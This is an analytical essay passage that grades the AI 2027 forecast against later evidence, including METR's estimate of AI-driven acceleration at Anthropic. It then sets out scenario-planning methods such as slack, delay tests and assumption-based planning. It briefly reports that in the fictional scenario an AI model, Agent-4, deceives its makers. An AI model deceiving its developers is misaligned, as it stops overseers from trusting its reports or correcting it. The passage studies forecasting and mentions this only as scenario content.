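*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is trying to catch up.

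| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, reach the public but are unreliable |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | "China Wakes Up": China starts to merge its companies' AI research under DeepCent |
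| January 2027 | A new model, Agent-2, triples the speed of algorithmic progress |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, and algorithmic progress is 4 times as fast |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast |
| October 2027 | News leaks that Agent-4 has deceived its makers, and OpenBrain has to choose between slowing down and racing on |

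Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, extends the chain of events to superintelligence by early 2028 and automation of most of the economy by about 2029.

Each AI step in AI 2027 depends on the one before it, as each machine in the fusion programme did. Agent-1 helps to train Agent-2, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 make the breakthroughs that lead to Agent-3. The political steps branch off from this sequence. China steals Agent-2 because its own models are falling behind, and the White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

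Kokotajlo and colleagues did not think events were more likely than not to keep to these dates. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and the rest in later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median falls in 2029.

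Lifland and colleagues report that Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, three years after the scenario's date. In the AXRP interview, Lifland also recalled giving only about 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. A late superhuman coder or a wrong detail would therefore not greatly surprise Lifland.

### February 2026: about 65% of the forecast pace

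In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's forecasts for 2025. They estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario for each numerical prediction, then combined the estimates into an overall pace of about 65%. Most of the predictions without numbers, such as the arrival of unreliable agents, were on schedule.

The individual measures varied a great deal:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
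|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | as the team's model projected | 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace |

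The last row has two figures because the team published a graph with an error. AI progress kept up with the curve the model actually produced, but not with the steeper one on the graph.

Computing power grew roughly as forecast, except perhaps in the largest training runs. The authors' best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

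The speed-up that AI gives to software research also lagged, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. By their estimates, it rose during 2025 but ended the year only about where they had originally put it at the start of the scenario.

The 65% also depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging by category gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power. The graders preferred categories because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and capability can be tracked directly.

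Lifland and Kokotajlo also listed figures to watch in 2026. In the scenario, by the end of that year AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion. Coding tasks provide a much looser test, because the original model implied that AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks by then, while a newer model, set to the scenario's speed, implied about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

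### Rescaling the dates

If events move at a constant fraction p of the scenario's pace, an event forecast for m months after publication arrives after m / p months. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and forecast full automation of coding around January 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that arrives after 32 months, in December 2027. Superintelligence, forecast for about 33 months after publication, arrives after 51, in mid-2029.

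The scenario stretches. Takeoff starts 11 months late and ends 18 months late, because it lasts a year and a half instead of a year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in chips and staff. They first set the AI Futures Model to reproduce the rescaled takeoff without this slowdown, and then added it. In the model, takeoff now ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, twice as long as in the scenario. Both personally expected full coding automation later than mid-2028, and Kokotajlo expected a takeoff of only about one year.

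### August 2026: 70–90%

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. At 75%, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027.

Part of the change from February came from a new method, which dropped forecasts whose dates had long passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power. This removed SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses, but also figures that had been mostly on pace, so the net effect is unclear. The largest remaining error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. The authors had measured attention with a survey that showed no change, and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure.

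The rescaled date had little effect on anyone's forecast. It moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) one month earlier. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo and Halstead each still gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive by January 2027, about when the scenario predicted it.

### November 2026: five months ahead

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

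Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less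 than its competitors do.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which agrees with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It had reached the level of the scenario's 24th month 19 months after publication, a pace multiplier of about 1.26.

This is a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, since experiments also need chips.

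In August, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. The team changed its forecasts accordingly. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, but now the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown in development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

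They reached the new date for SAR by several methods:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

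The scenario's date, September 2027, falls in the middle of these dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods all assume that recent trends at one company will continue, and most of them use that company's reports about itself. Staff reports can differ greatly from other measurements. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their average coding speed-up at 4 times, according to Lifland and colleagues. METR's study of programmers earlier that year found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low.

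The conclusion is also sensitive to METR's uncertainty. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range, and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, then AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3^0.8, or 1.23. The scenario has OpenBrain at about that level in early 2026. Its algorithmic progress is then 50% faster, which makes overall progress about 25% faster because half of it comes from better algorithms. On those figures, the acceleration would be more than half a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

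### Reasons to doubt the recovery

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because the terms of the study let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it had to leave out. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% attributed to AI is therefore a judgement by people who saw the data. That figure matters a great deal, because faster growth in chips or staff would not feed back on itself as AI research does.

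Two related judgements point the same way as METR's assessment, although neither is independent of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has crossed this second threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had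 met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. The following month, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Either the speed-up is very recent or too small to show in the index, or the two statements conflict.

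Anthropic and DeepMind could both be right, since AI may be speeding up one company and not the other. A speedup at one company would be enough for the scenario's AI steps, which follow only the leading company. For the same reason, a forecaster should not use METR's figure of 2 as the pace of the whole industry. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer.

Evidence about whether AI can invent new methods is less favourable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a training technique that has an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper. They then asked recent models that had never seen the paper to find a technique that improved results as much. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

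This early result from a single technique does not contradict METR. AI can speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments that people have thought of. But a SAR would also have to come up with the ideas, so the test bears more directly on the 2027 date for SAR than today's acceleration does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no clear obstacle to further acceleration, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that obstacles could still appear. The most obvious possible obstacle is a shortage of good research ideas.

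### Steps that missed for other reasons

The pace multiplier covers only numerical predictions. Several other steps went differently from the scenario, and a change of speed does not explain all of these differences.

| Step | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents help programmers substantially | early 2026 | on time |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | mid-2025 | still 81% at the end of 2025 |
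| AI speeds up AI research | 1.9 times for software by the end of 2026 | behind in February and August, ahead in November |
| China's best models are about six months behind | mid-2026 | about seven months |
| China merges its AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months in late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| Leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | mid-2026 | not yet achieved by August 2026 |

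The benchmark score was simply late. Security may be late too, because companies are still working on it. Lifland and colleagues based their verdict on security partly on the fact that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against AI agents. They thought the companies might be protecting their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better than their systems in general.

China's change of policy is harder to classify. The authors, who are not experts on China, thought they would probably have heard by August if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring chips. The government could still do this later, but the decision is not a product of AI research, so AI progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is no reason to expect it in early 2027, for example.

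The narrow lead is not a delay, because the forecast described who would be competing and how closely, and time passing does not make a nine-month lead more likely. One reader of the grading commented that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas.

### What the later stages needed

Agent-3 requires Agent-2, computing power and time, and none of the AI steps depends on China's policy or the size of OpenBrain's lead. So if METR is right about the acceleration, superhuman coding and research could arrive roughly on schedule even if politics look quite different from the scenario's.

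The theft of Agent-2 depends on more conditions. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence agencies have spies inside OpenBrain but believe they may get only one chance to steal a model, so they wait for one better than Agent-1. Weaker security would make the theft easier and perhaps earlier, but without the merger China would gain less from it. By February 2027 the scenario has 40% of China's AI computing power at one secure site, cut off from outside networks. DeepCent runs the stolen model there, and retaliatory American cyberattacks do little damage. If rival companies held those chips, the stolen model would be harder to exploit and the retaliation would probably do more harm.

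The choice between racing and slowing down also depends on rivalry. When OpenBrain's leaders learn that Agent-4 has deceived them, one argument for continuing is that China is only a few months behind, according to the AI Futures Project. That remains plausible, since the gap is about seven months even without a theft. An American rival two months behind would create the same pressure. The scenario could therefore still reach its racing ending, with competition between American companies replacing competition with China.

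Slowing down would be harder if several companies were nearly level. In AI 2027, the White House considers a contingency plan to take computing power from the trailing companies and give it to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The plan relies on there being a clear leader. Without one, the government would have to pick a company or make all of them slow down together.

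In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027 and does not release a comparable product until July, when it puts out a smaller version of Agent-3. A company with only a two-month lead would probably lose customers to rivals with better products if it did this. If companies release their best models sooner for that reason, the public and most of the government would learn what AI can do earlier than in the scenario, where they underestimate it well into 2027.

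One stage of the scenario, the choice to race or slow down, depends on its calendar date. It comes 30 months after publication, but at the 65% pace it would come after 46 months, in February 2029, a few weeks after a new American president takes office. The scenario's president has spent months getting to know OpenBrain and its models, while a new one would have to decide almost at once. If the November forecasts are right, the choice would fall well within the present president's term, and a new president would not face it.

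### How far to trust the rescaling

In the method Kokotajlo describes, a forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track or heading in a different direction. If they are on track, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving and adjusts the forecast. This is a good practice because a forecaster who claims that only the timing was off has to estimate by how much.

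The method assumes that one pace describes the whole scenario, but in February the measures were progressing at different rates. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had forecast. It also said the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of AI's real-world abilities. Revenue was at 80% in the February scoring, though a reply on behalf of the scenario said it had since risen above the forecast.

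The criticism was sound in February. A takeoff depends on AI speeding up research, so the measure of that speedup should have counted for more than data centres did. By November it was the measure that had moved ahead of the scenario. This may not vindicate AI 2027, because some of the jump from far behind to well ahead may come from a change in method. The earlier figure came largely from estimates of how much faster staff work, and the later one from the growth of benchmark scores at a single company.

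The choice of average also shifts the projected date of full coding automation by eleven months. The date is May 2027 at 84%, the median of the individual predictions, and April 2028 at 58%, the bottom of the range for categories.

The third step, checking whether events have moved in a different direction, has no stated threshold. AI 2027's own August assessment rated events as roughly on track, even though the lead was much narrower than forecast and China had not changed course. That rating is fair for AI capabilities but doubtful for politics, and a single multiplier for the whole scenario hides the difference.

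Rescaling also assumes that events will keep their past average pace relative to the scenario. The scenario's steps speed up as AI helps with research, and a constant multiplier preserves that pattern. But if AI's contribution arrives late and then grows quickly, as METR's report suggests, the multiplier rises. Between February and August, the forecast date for coding automation moved from about the end of 2027 to mid-2027 for this kind of reason, and averaging 2025 data could not have predicted the change.

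The November revision raises a different problem. Suppose the August model was right to give a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more. Suppose also that METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not (both invented figures). The chance that the acceleration is real is then

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's figure, which requires distrusting the August model. That is reasonable, because they had always said the model was uncertain. But their earliest date for SAR, February 2027, comes from the same model, restricted to the small share of simulations that matched the surprising result. The dates moved later when they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. They looked for the reason the model had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion. Until someone explains the failure,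 the simpler extrapolations to mid- or late 2027 are probably a better guide than the model's February date.

### Situational Awareness after two years

An older forecast has missed in a similar place. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. That date has not yet arrived, and METR's report makes the claim look more plausible than it did a year ago.

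Aschenbrenner's clearest miss after two years concerned open models, which anyone can download. He expected them to have a much harder time competing because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, but the best open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. *AI 2027* did better. In its scenario, an open model matches OpenBrain's previous public model by early 2026.

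The miss affects a later stage of Aschenbrenner's argument. He urged American labs to guard their secrets so that the country would have a comfortable lead and could use part of it to make AI safe. If the best open model is a few months behind the frontier, anyone who can download and run it is at most a few months behind too, and better security cannot make the lead longer than that.

Both forecasts were therefore more accurate about how fast AI would improve than about who would have it. Two cases are not much evidence, and these two are not independent. Kokotajlo also worked at OpenAI, and both forecasts extended many of the same trends in computing power and algorithms.

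## Features that keep later stages standing

The AI steps in *AI 2027* can still happen although its forecasts about rival companies and China have missed, because they don't depend on those forecasts. Whether a later stage can still happen after a slip depends much more on which earlier forecasts it relies on than on how accurate the dates were. Seven features of a scenario's structure make its later stages more likely to remain possible after a slip, though each has limits.

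### Slack where paths meet

Slack is especially useful before a step that depends on several jobs. Suppose a step needs three independent jobs, each with a 30% chance of finishing six months late. The step then has a 34% chance of starting on time. Starting one of the jobs six months early raises that to 49%. Leaving a six-month gap between the planned end of all three jobs and the start of the step raises it to 100%, because the same gap covers whichever jobs are late, but it also makes the forecast six months later.

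Slack is a fixed amount, so it protects poorly against general slowness, which adds more delay the longer the work lasts. At 80% of the forecast pace, a 24-month job finishes six months late and a 48-month job finishes twelve months late. Steps that come late in a scenario therefore need more slack than early ones. Slack also helps more if people can use the waiting time. ITER's suppliers kept making parts while the vessel was late, which helped reduce a nine-year slip at the start to a four-year slip later on.

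### Routes that fail for different reasons

A second route to a stage helps only if the problem that delayed the first doesn't also delay the second. While chip makers waited for EUV, they could use multiple patterning because it ran on machines they already had. NASA's two lunar landers protect against a fault in one design, but both depend on the same rocket and capsule to bring astronauts to them.

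To find shared causes, a forecaster can ask who supplies each route, who pays for it, and which problems its builders have not yet solved. Two routes that share a supplier, a budget or an unsolved problem may be little more reliable than one.

Alternative routes also disappear if nobody maintains them, and they are easy to cut because they cost money while the first route still looks likely to work. An alternative may also lead to a slightly different result. If seaplanes bring fewer guests to the island than a ferry would have, the hotel can open, but a second hotel that depended on the first being full may never be built.

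### Events instead of dates

A scenario usually gives every step a date, but few steps have to happen on a particular date. If a step can start as soon as its prerequisites are met, a six-month delay in an earlier step delays it by at most six months.

Planners can limit a job's dates in scheduling software with what GAO's *Date Constraints* calls soft and hard constraints. A soft constraint stops the job from starting or finishing before a certain date but lets it slip later. A hard constraint keeps the scheduled date from slipping even if the work before it is late, so it hides delays. According to GAO's *Using Date Constraints*, fixing a date in a schedule does not make the work happen on that date, and schedules full of fixed dates begin to "look more like calendars than schedules". A month-by-month scenario has the same problem. Readers can't tell whether an event happens in March because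 March matters or because the author had to pick a month.

Soft constraints can also do harm. In the schedule for the US Army's Global Combat Support System, 60% of the activities, or 1,360, had a date before which they could not start. GAO found that 87% of these dates affected when the work began. In such a programme, late jobs delay the work that follows, but early finishes don't let that work start sooner.

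The weakness of an event-driven step is that it can be delayed indefinitely, with no fixed date pressing people to finish.

### Few closing windows

A delay can end the scenario by pushing any stage past the close of its window, but the number of windows is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose that one stage is due at month 24 and its window closes at month 30, while another is due at month 120 and its window closes at month 130. If an early slip delays every stage by the same amount, only the smaller margin matters. Both stages can still happen after a delay of up to six months, but a seven-month delay makes the earlier one miss its window.

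If everything slows by the same factor, the later window is easier to miss, even though it allows more delay. The month-24 stage has six months to spare and needs a pace multiplier of at least 24/30, or 0.80, to arrive by month 30. The month-120 stage has ten months to spare but needs at least 120/130, or about 0.92, to arrive by month 130. At a pace of 0.85, only the month-24 stage arrives in time.

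Even after every known window is removed, a scenario can still break down when a milestone slips, because some windows can't be seen until they close, as happened with Europe's Mars rover when Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Conclusions that hold whoever comes first

If a scenario reaches the same conclusion whichever rival wins, a delay to one of them can't overturn it. For example, "Some company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher" holds whichever company is ahead, while "OpenBrain uses its nine-month lead to make its AI safe" depends on OpenBrain having that lead. A modest delay can greatly change the odds of a close race, so an author who expects a close race should write either a conclusion that fits both results or two branches.

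This feature fails when what happens next depends on who wins, as it does for an island council that pays for a pier but loses the ferry.

### Stages that pay for themselves

The later stages of a delayed scenario still need funding. If each stage earns the money for the next, as it did for chip makers, funders have a reason to continue even when the final stage is years behind schedule.

Planners can sometimes design for this by building in stages. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Smit and Moraitis for valuing such plans, using the example of an airport that expands in stages because demand growth is uncertain. The method also accounts for the risk that an investor who waits will lose the chance to move before a rival.

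A profitable stage does not guarantee that the next one will happen, since that one has to be profitable too. Chip makers kept making money from 300 mm wafers and never moved to 450 mm.

### Claims stated with less detail

A milestone is more likely to be met if its definition includes only what the next stage needs. For example, the forecast of a worldwide ISDN network failed because of a detail that later stages might not have needed.

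A less detailed forecast gives less information. Suppose the island's ferry could start in any of the 60 months from January 2029 to December 2033. "In July 2030" rules out 59 of those months, "in 2030" rules out 48, and "by the end of 2033" rules out none. The vaguest claim would stay true after almost any slip, but nobody could use it to decide when to open a hotel.

An author can make the same claim at several levels of detail and give a probability for each, such as 25% that a milestone arrives in July 2030, 60% that it arrives sometime in 2030 and 90% that it arrives by the end of 2033. After a slip, readers can then see which claims failed and which still stand. This works only if the author publishes all the levels at the start.

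### A delay test

Engineers check a schedule by delaying a task on purpose. If they extend the task far beyond its slack, the milestone that depends on it should slip, according to GAO's *Best Practice 5*. If the milestone does not move, the schedule's logic may be unrealistic or a link may be missing. The agency that oversees American defence contracts includes a critical path test among its 14 measures of a contractor's schedule, according to GAO's *DOD Defense Contract Management Agency*. In this test, the tester adds a long delay, often 600 days, to an unfinished task on the critical path, as near the start as possible, and notes how far the end date moves, according to the scheduling consultancy Tensix (2017).

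The length of the delay is unimportant there because the engineers only want to know whether the chain is complete. In a scenario it matters a great deal, because a short delay and a long one can have different kinds of result. A forecaster can adapt the test as follows:

1. Draw the dependencies. For each stage, list what it needs, and note whether it needs all of those things or any one of them.
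2. Mark each step as event-driven or calendar-bound. For each calendar-bound step, write down the date, where it comes from, and who could move it.
3. Delay one milestone by several amounts and leave everything else unchanged. Pick amounts just below and just above each margin, such as the slack before a merge, the time until a window closes or the lead over a rival.
4. Record whether each later stage absorbs the delay, shifts, gets rerouted or breaks.

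In an example scenario, A is due at month 24, B follows A and takes 12 months, and C follows B and takes 6, so C ends at month 42. In version 1, B can't happen unless it starts by month 30. Version 2 has no such deadline, and it has a second route to C that doesn't need A or B and is ready at month 52.

| A is late by | C ends in version 1 | C ends in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | month 42 | month 42 |
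| 4 months | month 46 | month 46 |
| 6 months | month 48 | month 48 |
| 12 months | never | month 54 |
| 16 months | never | month 58 |
| 36 months | never | month 58 |

Both versions give the same forecast and respond identically to a slip of up to six months, so testing only a four-month slip would make them look equally sturdy. In version 1, a seven-month slip ends the scenario. In version 2, a slip of d months moves the end of C to month min(36 + d, 52) + 6, so C is never more than 16 months late. With a 36-month slip, B still happens, but it ends at month 72, over a year after C. The test records each stage separately because the same slip can shift B and reroute C.

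Scheduling software with a hard constraint on B would get the 12-month slip in version 1 wrong. It would keep B at month 30, six months before A finishes, and show C ending at month 48.

The forecaster also has to count the cases that never finish. Suppose A has a 50% chance of being on time, 25% of being 4 months late, 15% of being 12 months late and 10% of being 36 months late. In version 1, C happens 75% of the time and ends at month 43 on average when it does. In version 2, C always happens and ends at month 46 on average. A record of only completed scenarios would make version 1 look better, because it would omit the 25% of cases in which a long delay to A prevents C.

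Two further runs test causes that affect more than one step. The first delays the second route along with A. If both are 36 months late, B finishes before the second route is ready at month 88, and C ends at month 78, the full 36 months late. The other run slows every step by the same factor, because delaying a single milestone can't produce a stretch. Version 1 survives if the pace multiplier is at least 0.80, the value at which A ends exactly at month 30.

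A larger scenario needs a computer. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes Robust Decision Making, in which analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how well a plan performs across many plausible futures. When nobody can give credible probabilities, this is more useful than the earlier schedule simulations, which estimated how likely each finishing date was.

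### Assumption-based planning

The delay test finds only the weaknesses in what the forecaster has drawn. If nobody had noticed the month-30 deadline, version 1 would have passed every run. RAND, a non-profit research institute, developed a method for finding such hidden conditions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues set out five steps:

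1. List the assumptions about the future on which the plan depends.
2. Identify those that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Choose shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption fails.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does.

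The important assumptions are those whose failure would force large changes to the plan. Dewar calls them "load-bearing" in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. The Army assumed it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but that assumption was not load-bearing because the Army could fight alone without changing its plans much. It also assumed its long-range weapons would work, and the plan would have been in serious trouble if they didn't.

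Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept for future warfare. The documents stated 15, and the researchers inferred the other eight from the text and interviews. In their published sample, only unstated assumptions were arguably load-bearing. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of the later book, also traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

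To find out which assumptions could fail, the researchers asked 16 analysts and Army officers at RAND to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, the participants had to work out the Army's new role. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions showed which changes the participants considered possible, and the researchers matched those changes to the assumptions. The researchers carried four assumptions forward, including the one about long-range weapons.

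The oil company Shell used signposts and hedges when it was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The plan assumed high gas prices, which could collapse if western Europe dropped its informal limit of 35% on the Soviet share of its gas market. Shell's planners therefore looked for people who might lead an opening of the Soviet Union, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months before. This account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, and it describes a single success with no comparison case.

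Hedges can backfire. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand your ground and look fierce. The hedge is to back away to get a head start if the animal attacks, but this may provoke the attack.

Dewar and colleagues decide when to act by asking how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there will be and how long the response takes. In version 1, the load-bearing assumption is that A will finish by month 30. If negotiating a later deadline for B takes eight months (an invented figure), the talks must begin by month 22. But A is not due until month 24, so planners who wait for A to miss its date will start two months too late. They need an earlier signpost, such as A's halfway point, due at month 12. If A reaches it after month 15 and continues at the same pace, it will finish after month 30.

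The method considers one failed assumption at a time. With M vulnerable assumptions there are 2^M − 1 combinations of failures, which is 15 for four assumptions and more than eight million for 23. Dewar and colleagues decided that exploring combinations was not worth the work, except in special cases. Yet one cause can break several assumptions together. By their own account, signs in 1985 of a Soviet break-up would have weakened assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and NATO at once. Grouping assumptions by what could break them would keep the number of cases small and still catch such failures.

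The method also needs a plan that involves choices. When RAND applied it to a list of everything the Army would buy with unlimited money, the assumptions it found were too general to be useful. Applying it to a scenario in which nobody runs short of money, time or chips will probably be just as uninformative.

### Do scenario methods improve judgement?

Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and proposed judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because people can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

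Stronger evidence has been scarce. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two had conflicting results on confidence. MBA students gave wider forecast ranges after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates became more confident. In the third, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made 252 management students less susceptible to how a choice was framed. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than standard strategy tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

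Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops in which experts judged real transport investments, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. The experts gave their opinions before and after either working through a single scenario or discussing several. At a US ocean port, about 70% of the judgements changed after the experts had seen several scenarios, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

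A single scenario pulled opinions towards the future it described. Among the judgements that changed, 47% became more favourable to the investment, compared with 63% where the experts had found the investment useful in their scenario. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that a causal story makes an outcome seem more likely, and is a reason to be careful with a scenario that has only one branch.

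Experts were more willing to keep their options open after workshops that used several scenarios together. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share favouring a much more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. The workshops had no comparison group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, and the significance test treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

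*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared people who received scenarios with people who received forecasts. The scenario group chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This is the best evidence that scenarios improve decisions, though a strategy that guards against the worst case can perform worse than the alternatives if the most likely future occurs.

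Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants at four companies moved towards more intuitive decision-making, which may or may not be an improvement. As late as 2023, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso believed that their study, *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, was the first to measure how scenarios affect the quality of decisions in technology development.

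The evidence is weakest on forecasting. Researchers can measure confidence or a preference for flexibility in a day, but checking a 30-year judgement about a port would take decades. The transport workshops therefore can't show whether the experts' new opinions were more accurate than their old ones.

Organisations also often use scenarios in ways that could not improve a decision. Chermack and colleagues, who advocate scenario planning, summarise a study by Wade and others of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the exercise as box-ticking, and most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the results affected their strategy.

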